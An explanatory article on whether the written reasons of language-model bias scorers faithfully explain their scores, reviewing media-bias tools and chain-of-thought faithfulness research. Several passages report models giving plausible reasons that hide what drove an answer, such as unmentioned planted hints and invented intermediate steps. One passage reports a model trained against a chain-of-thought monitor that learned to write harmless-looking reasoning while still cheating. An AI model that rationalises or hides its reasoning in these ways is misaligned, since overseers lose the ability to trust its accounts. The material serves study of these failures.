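# Do Written Reasons Explain Automated Bias Scores? Transparency and Faithfulness in Language-Model Scorers

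## How a language model scores a text for bias and gives its reasons

A bias score is a number or category that indicates how politically slanted, stereotyped or hostile a text is. Media researchers long relied on trained people for these ratings. Many now use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can read far more text for far less money. They often have the model write reasons for its score too. Some people think these reasons make the score open to inspection, others think they do not explain the score at all, and others think they are an imperfect but useful guide.

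The scorer is the model that reads the text and gives the score, though much of the literature calls it a "judge". Its rationale is any reasons it writes before or after the score.

Bias scores measure different things. Political slant is usually scored from left to right. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used a scale from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), and gave the scorer one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer on each topic for comparison. For stereotyping, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, had language models write essays on questions such as why women are better leaders than men, and had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, score them. An essay that treated both groups evenly got 0. Mild favouritism towards the group that the question praised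 got 1, strong favouritism with sweeping generalisations got 2, and an essay that took the other group's side got −1. GPT-4o matched 93.3% of the human annotations, while agreement between humans was 91.7%. Toxicity scores cover insults, threats and hateful language, commonly on a scale from harmless to severe. Some scorers return a label instead of a number. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, had Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, label news articles either "biased" or "neutral".

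Such a score covers only part of what people mean by media bias. *Does Welsh Media Need a Review?* (Parry-Jones, 2026), a study of the Welsh political news outlet Nation.Cymru, separates coverage bias (how much attention a party gets), gatekeeping bias (which stories the outlet runs or ignores) and statement bias (whether the coverage is favourable). A scorer that reads one text at a time can measure only statement bias. An outlet could leave out every story favourable to a party and still get neutral scores for everything it publishes.

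### One scoring call

For each score, the researcher sends the model one prompt containing the instructions, the scale and the text. The model replies with a score and, if requested, a rationale. Researchers can set up this exchange in many ways. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), for example, compares scoring prompts.

The scales include 1 to 7, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and the prompts come in three levels of detail. The shortest prompt gives little more than the task and the scale. The middle one adds fuller instructions and three worked examples. The longest also describes each anchor value on the scale and includes a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

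Here is an invented example. A scorer works on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), with 50 as neutral. Its prompt contains one sentence, with the name of a news outlet above it:

> The Republican governor's reckless scheme will gut rural hospitals.

The scorer returns 28, clearly on the liberal side, with this rationale: "The text uses loaded words ('reckless', 'gut') to attack a Republican governor's policy." The rationale does not mention the outlet.

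It is hard to tell whether that rationale explains the score of 28, even though most readers would accept it. The prompt also included the outlet's name, and the model may have based the score partly on what its training data contained about where that outlet usually stands. The same sentence under another outlet's name might have scored 40.

"Bias" has two senses here. The bias that the scorer rates is a property of the sentence, while the scorer's own bias is a tendency to rate texts by things that should not count, such as the outlet's name when the task is to judge the wording. There is some basis for concern about the scorer's own bias, as Eldifrawi and colleagues cite work by Yang and Menczer in which language models gave higher credibility ratings to left-leaning web domains.

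A scorer can have biases unrelated to politics. When a prompt lists several criteria, their order can shift the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this on stories and news summaries and found that a criterion's place in the list made a significant difference in 58 of 60 combinations of scorer and criterion. Scorers can also interpret the same instructions differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, two models used the same prompt to grade answers for political even-handedness, and their disagreements suggested that Claude put more weight than the other model did on whether the paired answers were comparable in substance and presentation. Phan and colleagues found that scorers differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, so they used one model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) as the scorer in training and another (GPT-5.5) to measure the results.

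### Reasons before the score, or after it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each new token depends on everything that stands before it, including what the model itself has just written. The order of score and rationale therefore matters. Write *x* for the prompt, *r* for the rationale, *s* for the score, and M(· | *x*) for the model's probabilities over what comes next, given *x*. The two orders are then:

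- reasons first: *r* ~ M(· | *x*), then *s* ~ M(· | *x*, *r*)
- score first: *s* ~ M(· | *x*), then *r* ~ M(· | *x*, *s*)

In the first line, the rationale is one of the inputs to the score, so a different rationale could lead to a different score. This is a chain of thought, at least when the model writes its reasons out step by step. In the second line, the model produces the score before the rationale, so the rationale cannot have influenced it. This is an after-the-fact justification, and the score influences the rationale instead. Once the scorer in the invented example has printed 28, it writes reasons for 28, and if it had printed 60, it would have written reasons for 60.

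A score written after the reasons can depend on them, but it may not, and the model might have given a 28 whatever reasons it wrote. An explanation written after the score can still be correct. The words that lowered the score remain in the prompt when the model writes the explanation, and it may well name the right ones.

Parry-Jones used a reasons-first prompt for Nation.Cymru. A small classifier first picked out mentions of political parties in loaded language. Each mention then went to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one sentence of context on either side. Claude wrote one sentence of reasoning, followed by a 1 or 0 for whether the bias was aimed at the named party, and a sentiment score of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The prompt also included a self-check and examples of the difference between a speaker and a target. In "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", for instance, the language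 is negative, but Plaid Cymru is the speaker.

Putting the reasoning first might help in a case like that, because once the model has written that Plaid is the speaker, the 1 or 0 that comes next can draw on it. Parry-Jones reports that this order improved the classifications, but gives no figure for the gain. Parry-Jones also checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with Claude's labels in 92% of them. This is evidence about the labels, but it doesn't show whether the written reasoning was a true account of how Claude reached them.

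*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite order, with the score before the explanation. Its prompt to GPT-4o contains a transcript and a scale from 0 (strong liberal bias) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (strong conservative bias). After the instruction to assign a score, the prompt continues, "Then, provide an explanation for your score in fewer than 30 words." The required format also puts the score on the line above the explanation. GPT-4o does no hidden reasoning before it answers, so these explanations are after-the-fact justifications in the strict sense.

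Many papers use "chain of thought" whether the model gives its reasons before the label or after it, and a prompt can appear to ask for reasons first while producing the label first. The bias prompt of Eldifrawi and colleagues does this. It tells the model to find loaded terms and other framing cues, note which way each one leans, weigh them together, judge how strong the evidence is, and only then classify the article. But it also restricts the output to the label followed by an explanation. Llama-3.3-70B has no hidden space to work in, so it never writes down the steps that the explanation is supposed to rest on. The paper describes its modules as "zero-shot CoT" (chain of thought without worked examples) and elsewhere speaks of "post-hoc justifications", which is the accurate description of the prompt as Llama ran it.

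Whether reasoning comes before the label depends on the model as well as the prompt. Eldifrawi and colleagues also tried their bias prompt on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning model", which normally writes a long passage of working before its answer. With such a model, reasoning can come before the label even though the answer itself begins with the label. Many newer models work this way, often with the working partly or wholly hidden, and developers offer a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much working the model produces.

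Studies do not always fix the model's reasoning effort. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) left it at each vendor's default, which was medium for the Gemini model and undocumented for the DeepSeek model on the service that ran it. The scorers in that study return a verdict followed by an explanation. The explanation may be a fair summary of the model's hidden reasoning, or it may be text composed separately from it, and the fact that it comes after the verdict does not show which.

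Writing out reasons before the verdict can improve a model's scoring, but how much seems to depend on the model and the task. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on general answer quality, not bias, by comparing scorers that explained themselves first with the same scorers giving only a verdict. Without the explanation, results generally got worse on the easier set of questions. On the harder set, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the best held steady or improved slightly.

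### Faithful, plausible and complete

A rationale can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what caused the score, or by its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with the reasons people would give or accept. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. Their example is a system with a separate component that learns to write explanations from human-written examples. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match how the system made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind.

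Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found rationales of that sort in ordinary question answering. They asked language models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, the same questions with X and Y swapped. Sometimes a model answered "Yes" both times, with a coherent-looking argument for each. The two answers cannot both be right, though either argument might convince a reader who saw it alone. When a model does this systematically, something other than the sizes of X and Y must be affecting its answers, perhaps a tendency to say "Yes". The rate reached 13% among the production models in the study, but was much lower for two reasoning models of the time: 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on.

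A rationale is complete if it mentions every factor that affected the score, and it can be incomplete without containing anything false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this point in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* with an experiment on multiple-choice questions. They told small Llama and Gemma models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, right or wrong, picked at random from those the model had not chosen. Some models then switched to that option and wrote a chain of thought that never mentioned the professor. A common test counts every such case as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the computation inside a model is spread over many parts at once, so any account of it in a few sentences must omit something.

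They also replaced some of these chains of thought with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than a fifth of cases, so the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the professor. A missing factor is therefore poor grounds for dismissing the rest of a rationale, though some of the written steps may still be inaccurate, since a false step can change an answer too.

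The invented rationale could be any of these things. If "reckless" and "gut" each lowered the score and the outlet's name had no effect, the rationale is faithful, and complete with respect to those factors. If the name also lowered the score, the rationale is accurate but incomplete. If the scorer would have given almost any text under that name a 28, the rationale is plausible but unfaithful. The rationale's wording is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires changing those words in the text, or the outlet's name, and seeing whether the score changes.

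## The case for asking the scorer to write out its reasons

A reader who sees only a score of 28 can call it too low but can't say where the scorer went wrong. If the scorer adds that "reckless" and "gut" attack a Republican governor's policy, the reader can reply that "gut" is ordinary headline English for a deep cut, or that criticising one governor's plan does not make a sentence liberal. This is the contestability argument for rationales. People who build scorers also argue that readers can check quoted words against the text, that a rationale can show when the model has misread its instructions or attributed a quotation to the wrong person, and that a model gives better scores when it reasons first.

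### Disputing a score

*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, run from the University of Pennsylvania, that rates articles from 21 major news publishers. GPT-4o reads each article without being told who published it. It writes a short paragraph on how the article supports Democrats or Republicans, then gives a lean score from −5 (strong support for Democrats) to 5 (strong support for Republicans). The builders put the paragraph first because they think it makes the scores more consistent, and because it leaves a summary that people can read.

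Some users want more than the label. In *Media Bias Detector*, Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 experts in journalism, communications and political science about the site. A political scientist asked for explanations of labels such as "Strong Democrat", or for example articles. A communications researcher wanted to read the articles themselves, to see how the model handled mixed cases such as hopeful passages in a bleak climate story. Both wanted material they could use to dispute a label. Other experiments are needed to find out whether rationales help people find errors or just make them trust the score more.

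According to the preprint of *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), annotators also check the topic and subtopic labels of about 150 articles a day and replace any they think are wrong. Each week the team reviews the model's accuracy and changes the topic list or the prompts if it has dropped too far. In June 2025 the topic was right for 86.5% of articles and the subtopic for 83.1%. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model that assigns these labels, gives no reasons for them, so daily monitoring doesn't depend on rationales.

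GPT-4o does give reasons for its political lean scores, and the team had people check them in a one-off exercise. Three doctoral students in communication each read 50 articles, chosen to cover the whole range of lean and tone. They first read GPT-4o's written analysis and said how far they agreed with it. Then they saw the score and either confirmed it or chose another. They clearly agreed with the analysis of lean in 73% of cases and disagreed, mildly or firmly, in 11%. For tone, they clearly agreed in 78% and disagreed in 5%. One annotator's main complaint was that some articles unrelated to politics got a lean score other than zero.

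This procedure lets people contest the reasons, but the preprint acknowledges that someone who reads a fluent argument for a score before forming a view may drift towards that score. It defends the procedure on the grounds that several labels can be reasonable for the same article, and that users of the site mostly need a label they would find reasonable.

For the 2026 article, the annotators chose their own scores. The average correlation between two annotators' lean scores was 0.756 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and between GPT-4o and an annotator it was 0.800. For tone, the figures were 0.772 and 0.786. So GPT-4o's scores agree with people's about as well as people's agree with each other, even when people see no rationale that could sway them.

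The results for article type, however, suggest that anchoring did matter. GPT-4o classed each article as a news report, an analysis or an opinion piece. Annotators who saw its label and justification agreed with the label 91% of the time. When annotators chose labels independently, their agreement with GPT-4o was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.577 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A percentage and a kappa are not directly comparable, so these figures don't give the size of the effect. But the annotators who saw GPT-4o's labels probably accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves.

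### Checking quotations and finding misread instructions

A simple search can show whether a quoted word appears in the text. If the rationale for the 28 had quoted the word "corrupt", which is not in the sentence, a reader would know at once that something was wrong.

The Media Bias Detector team prompts GPT-4o to justify its article-type label by "citing specific elements from the text", but its answers are not always specific enough to check. In one sample from the preprint, GPT-4o labels an Associated Press article about strikes in Beirut and Tehran as news analysis, partly because it "includes expert opinions and analysis". The justification names no expert and quotes no line, so a reader would have to go through the article to test the claim. A researcher who wants checkable reasons should probably ask for exact quotations. The argument for checking those quotations is strong in principle,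 but this study gives it little direct support, because the team's validation measured whether people agreed with the labels and justifications, not how often the cited elements were in the article.

A search also fails to catch quotations that are real but misattributed. Suppose an article reports that a senator called a plan "reckless", and the rationale attributes the word to the reporter. The search would find the word in the article and miss the error. A person who reads the surrounding sentence will still catch it, but would have had no reason to look there if the scorer had returned only a number. Software might catch some of these errors too. In a separate step, the Media Bias Detector uses GPT-4o to list every direct quotation with the speaker's name, job and affiliation. Researchers could compare the quotations in a rationale with a list like that, provided the list is accurate.

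Reasons can also show how a model applies its instructions. Haider and colleagues note that GPT-4o tends to rate articles supporting social justice movements as Democratic-leaning, even when they neither praise nor criticise a party. The reason it gives is that people associate these causes with Democrats. The prompt counts support for a party's viewpoints as support for the party, so this reading is defensible. But a researcher who wanted "lean" to mean open support for a party would see from these reasons that the prompt needed changing.

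*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, though it comes from rating short stories. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 rated the complexity of the same story on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude gave it 1 and DeepSeek gave it 3, while the human rating was 2. Both models identified the story as disjointed. Claude treated this as a lack of complexity, while DeepSeek counted the surreal, disjointed parts as adding some. The instructions didn't specify how to treat incoherence, and the two scores alone would not have revealed that gap in the instructions.

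Claude's reasoning also suggests that the story's irrelevance to its writing prompt may have lowered its complexity rating. Under the instructions, irrelevance should affect only a separate relevance score. Yet Claude began by observing that the story was unrelated to the prompt and ended by giving it the lowest possible rating for complexity. This doesn't prove that irrelevance lowered the rating, but researchers can test whether it did.

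### Does reasoning first improve the score?

Having a language model reason before it gives a rating goes back to G-Eval (2023), in which Yang Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate generated text. They claimed "better human alignment" in the title, meaning closer agreement with human raters. Later evidence partly supports the idea.

Haider and colleagues say that writing the analysis first improves consistency. When they ran the same prompts five times on 50 articles, the average correlation between runs was 0.99 for lean and 0.97 for tone, and the lean score was identical in all five runs for 35 articles. But they report no comparison with a prompt that asked only for the score, which might have produced equally stable scores. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* made that comparison for general answer quality, with mixed results.

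Most collections of human ratings contain scores without reasons, because writing reasons takes annotators much longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model, either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reconstruct what a rater might have been thinking. For a text *x* with human score *y*, the model wrote 16 separate passages of reasoning *t*₁, …, *t*₁₆, each ending in a score *y*ⱼ. The researchers kept the first *t*ⱼ for which *y*ⱼ = *y* and called it an inferred thinking trace. Because they checked only that the scores matched, they could keep a passage that reached the human score by bad reasoning.

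The team then trained a small DeepSeek reasoning model on these traces and scores. The model rated short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers, and none of these tasks involved bias. The team measured its agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Before training, the average tau was 0.197. Training on traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 0.281, while training on the scores alone gave 0.191.

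This looks like good evidence for reasoning, with two qualifications. First, on one task, rating how engaging a story was, training on the traces cut tau from 0.275 to 0.048. Second, the small model was built to reason before it answers, and training it on scores alone removed that step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why it did badly, so the result may not apply to a model designed to give a score directly.

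The team also used the traces to help models that outsiders cannot retrain. A language model extracted common patterns from the traces and turned them into a more detailed rating guide. With guides based on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the average tau between people and four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1) rose from 0.316 to 0.361. The four models also agreed more with each other, as their reliability score rose from 0.580 to 0.621. In the story example, Claude and DeepSeek both moved to the human rating of 2. These gains are modest, but they show that written reasons can improve scoring by improving the instructions.

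### A scorer that returns only an integer

Some researchers forbid reasons, since a single digit takes little computation to produce and is easy for software to read. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) told their scorers to answer 0, 1 or 2, with no "other text, explanation, or punctuation", and switched off the reasoning modes of two of the models. Their study is a useful test of the case for written reasons because it found a serious fault in scorers of this kind.

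The scorers read answers to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two named employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The scorer classified each answer as favouring one person, favouring the other or neutral. Llama-3.1-8B generated all 3,822 answers, which covered age, gender, religion, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status.

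Ryu and colleagues then damaged the answers in five ways:

- **typos**, such as swapped or missing letters
- **informal spelling**, such as "u" for "you", with fillers like "lol"
- **lost punctuation** and capital letters
- **colloquial markers**, a version of the informal spelling that used particles such as "lah" from several varieties of English in place of the fillers
- **a combination** of typos, informal spelling and lost punctuation

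They designed the changes to preserve the meaning but did not have people confirm this. They then counted how often each scorer changed its own verdict. The table shows the results at the level of damage they considered closest to real user text, where typos altered about 27% of words and the combination about 47%.

| Scorer | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | Combination: neutral to biased | Combination: biased to neutral |
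|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

With typos, Llama switched from neutral to biased 120 times as often as the reverse. The combination changed about 14% of Llama's originally neutral verdicts. GPT-5.4 showed no significant tendency in either direction. Across the four scorers, the combination produced the most new verdicts of bias on questions about religion (102) and disability (101), and the fewest on gender (39).

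"Biased" here means only that the scorer classified the answer as favouring one person. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the stereotype would suggest that person, or whether the original verdicts were correct. Even so, anyone using the weaker scorers on social media posts could find much more bias than in tidier versions of the same posts.

The study didn't test whether a rationale would have revealed the fault, but its examples suggest that it would have helped only sometimes. One answer states that there is no information about the stamina of an employee called Debra Reeves, and adds that one of the employees was exhausted by noon. Suppose a scorer reads a version full of typos and decides that the answer points to Reeves as the one who lacked stamina. A reader can check the answer and see the error if the rationale says that the answer describes her as exhausted, but may accept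 the score if the rationale says that Reeves is the only person named.

Neither rationale mentions the typos, and a reader who has only the damaged text can't compare its verdict with the one for the clean text. The imbalance of 240 to 2 shows up only when someone scores thousands of texts both clean and damaged. A rationale would also be unlikely to mention Llama's tendency to choose the person listed second. Llama already had this tendency on clean text, and 258 of its 288 new verdicts of bias under the combination favoured that person.

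Asking for reasons might have changed the verdicts. Ryu and colleagues think the scorer needs to take in the whole answer to reach a neutral verdict, but can reach a biased one from a surviving fragment. If so, writing out reasons first might help by making the scorer go through more of the answer. It could also make the verdicts worse, because even a few typos can disrupt a model's chain of thought, as Ryu and colleagues note, citing Gan and colleagues (2024).

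### What each use of a rationale requires

A reader can check a quotation in the rationale against the text even if the rationale is not faithful to what happened inside the model. This works whether the score or the reasons come first. In the Media Bias Detector's prompt for article type, the label comes first, but a reader can still check the elements that GPT-4o cites in its justification.

Better agreement with people doesn't require faithfulness either. Zhang and colleagues also gave a model the human score and asked it to explain how someone could have reached it. Rating guides based on these explanations raised tau on all three tasks tested, for example from 0.303 to 0.330 for how engaging a story was. The model had no access to the raters' thinking, so its explanations could help without being a true record of anyone's reasons.

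Using written reasons to find misread instructions depends only partly on whether the reasons are faithful. A strange reason is worth investigating whether or not it affected the score, because it may point to a gap in the prompt. But concluding that the misreading caused the score requires the rationale to be faithful on that point.

The same distinction applies when someone disputes a score. A reader can show that a stated reason is bad without knowing whether it affected the score, and a score with no good reason behind it should be checked again. But people who dispute a score usually want to know why they got it and what would change it. Suppose an editor accepts the rationale for the 28 and rewrites the sentence without "reckless" and "gut". If those words lowered the score, the new sentence should score closer to 50, but if the outlet's name produced the 28, the new sentence may well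 get 28 again.

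## The case that written reasons do not explain the score

If an editor removes "reckless" and "gut" because the rationale cited them, and the score stays at 28, the editor has relied on a rationale that nobody had tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that researchers far too often rely on models' written reasoning without testing it. They think chains of thought are useful for communicating with people and monitoring models, and object only to treating one as an explanation without further checks.

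The argument needs two premises: that chains of thought are often wrong about what produced the answer, and that a reader usually can't tell from the text which ones are wrong. If both are true, even an accurate rationale is not enough by itself, because the reader usually can't tell that it is accurate.

### Four requirements for an explanation

Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the important causes of an output and correctly describes how they led to it. It can leave out minor details of the computation. They divide this standard into four requirements, called causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

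Causal relevance means that each step of the reasoning affects the answer. A researcher could test this by replacing a step with its opposite. Suppose the scorer in the invented example wrote its reasons before its score, and the researcher changes them to say that "gut" is a neutral word. If the score stays at 28, the remark about "gut" was irrelevant.

Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the reasoning as a whole, not from something the reasoning hides. The paper's example is a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from. The scorer would fail in the same way if the outlet's name settled the score and the model then picked out words to justify it, even though everything in the rationale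 would be true of the sentence.

A complete rationale, in this sense, needs to include only the critical causes of the score. The rationale for the score of 28 would be incomplete if the outlet's name had lowered the score a lot, but not if the name had changed it by only a point.

Reasoning is sound if it is correct by the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law. The invented rationale is weak here, since a conservative challenger could attack a Republican governor in the same words. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately, but shortly afterwards they describe all four requirements as jointly necessary. For bias scores, it makes more sense to leave soundness out. If a scorer treats any criticism of a Republican as liberal, a researcher wants the rationale to report that rule rather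 than a better one.

These requirements fit reasoning that comes before the answer. A justification written after the score, like GPT-4o's in the study by Dutta and colleagues, automatically fails the relevance and dependence requirements, even if it names the features of the text that affected the score.

### Three kinds of failure

Barez and colleagues describe three ways a chain of thought can go wrong and what a reader can still conclude in each case.

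In bias-driven rationalisation, something in the prompt pushes the model towards an answer and the model gives other reasons for it. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced the model's computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, making up an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. Barez and colleagues call such reasoning "actively misleading", so a reader should not use it to infer how the model decided. That verdict is fair if the outlet's name alone produced the score of 28, but it seems too harsh if the text's wording also contributed. Zaman and Srivastava's objection to counting every unmentioned hint as unfaithful applies in that case.

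Silent error correction happens when a model makes a mistake in its written steps and then continues as if it had not. For example, it might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 but use 13 for that side when adding up the perimeter. A careful reader can spot this without any experiment. Barez and colleagues consider such reasoning partially useful because the answer is correct even if the written steps are not.

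This is less reassuring for bias scores, because there is no reference answer for how liberal a sentence is, whereas anyone can check that the triangle's perimeter is 30. Suppose the rationale called the governor a Democrat, which should push the score above 50, and the scorer still returned 28. The reader would learn that the score did not follow from the written steps, but not whether 28 was correct.

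Latent shortcuts are methods a model uses to reach its answer but leaves out of its written reasons. A scorer might have learned from its training data that "gut" and "rural hospitals" often appear together in liberal opinion pieces, and give a text a low score for resembling them while its rationale discusses loaded words. Barez and colleagues think this kind of failure can be detected only by looking inside the model. They call the written reasoning "lossy, not false" and consider it useful once someone has validated it.

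One of their own examples doesn't fit that description well. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. That reply was an after-the-fact justification, and unless the rest of the computation amounted to carrying, it was false and not just incomplete.

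Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for correct answers to competition mathematics questions that rested on plainly illogical steps. Human checks confirmed such a step in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode, 5 of 114 with it, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. In separate chats, these models also flagged an illogical step in all of those answers. This is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the strongest models are aware of their errors, because Claude without thinking also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions.

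### From Turpin to the studies of 2026

Most of the evidence for bias-driven rationalisation comes from experiments that plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Such biased prompts reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

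In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two early reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues rely on both studies.

Later results vary much more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The average acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A different classification method put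 the average for the same cases at 82.6%.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in this study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A figure like 39% therefore applies to one model under one set of hints and one counting rule, not to how often models in general conceal their reasons.

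How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on its type. In Young's results, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints about an answer they had supposedly given before. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that all of them followed some simple hints without mentioning them, though the size of the effect varied about tenfold. Except for Qwen3.5-122B, the models rarely did this with complex hints, which they could use only after some working. An outlet's name requires no working out, so it is probably more like a simple hint.

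A reader who sees only the final answer may also miss references to the hint. Young's keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also tested 12 open-weight models, found that the hint appeared only in the working in 55.4% of influenced cases and in neither place in 11.8%.

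People who use a bias scorer often see only the final answer, so this gap could matter a lot. But Young goes too far in calling it suppression. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask for reasons, so a model that answered briefly had little need to mention the hint. A scorer that has to give a rationale might mention more.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) provides evidence that does not depend on planted hints. It tests models' explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. It found chains of thought that omitted important parts of a decision, but these are individual examples and don't show how often this happens. None of the hint studies involved bias scoring. Most of their hints also gave the model an answer outright, whereas an outlet's name would only suggest a direction for the score.

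### Parallel computation and a single story

Barez and colleagues attribute much of the problem to parallel computation, which Zaman and Srivastava cite in defence of incomplete rationales. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may retrieve a memorised answer, recognise the 8 times table and compute the division in parallel, then output an explanation that describes long division. In the invented example, the loaded words, the word "Republican", the subject of rural hospitals and the outlet's name could all affect the score at the same time, but the rationale gives only one line of argument.

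A model may also have several routes to the same answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model's explanation of why √144 is 12 includes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model still answers 12 after someone deletes that step. When researchers block one route and another takes over, they call this the "hydra effect".

They conclude that the deleted step was not causally relevant, but this doesn't necessarily follow. If two routes are each enough to produce the answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model was using both. Likewise, "reckless" and "gut" might each be enough to produce a 28. Cutting one would then leave the score unchanged, and a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

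Parallel computation better explains why rationales are incomplete than why they are false. The paper's definition allows a faithful explanation to simplify, so a model that computes in parallel could still give a short, true summary. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the evidence about these mechanisms comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B.

Training may help explain why models give false reasons. When Baker and colleagues (2025) included a chain-of-thought monitor in a model's training rewards, the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat. A similar pressure could affect bias scorers if developers reward rationales that people like, because plausible reasons can earn that reward whether or not they are faithful.

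### How many researchers rely on it

To find out how often researchers treat chains of thought as explanations, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post preprints. They took the most recent papers, from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. They then sorted them into five levels:

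- **Level 0:** the paper makes no claim that the reasoning helps people understand the model.
- **Level 1:** it makes such a claim only in passing, for example with an adjective in the abstract.
- **Level 2:** it shows the reasoning to people as an explanation, but its main results don't depend on this.
- **Level 3:** its method treats the reasoning as an account of what the model computed, for example by diagnosing errors from it.
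- **Level 4:** it relies on the reasoning for safety, for example to detect deception or to argue that a system is ready to use.

GPT-4o sorted the papers using excerpts of up to 12,000 characters from each. Papers that never used words such as "interpretability" or "transparency" went straight to level 0. GPT-4o put 18.6% of the papers at level 3 and 3.1% at level 4, so 21.7% depended on the reasoning being faithful. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). In law and finance, it was close to the average (3 of 13). The overall share did not fall over the period.

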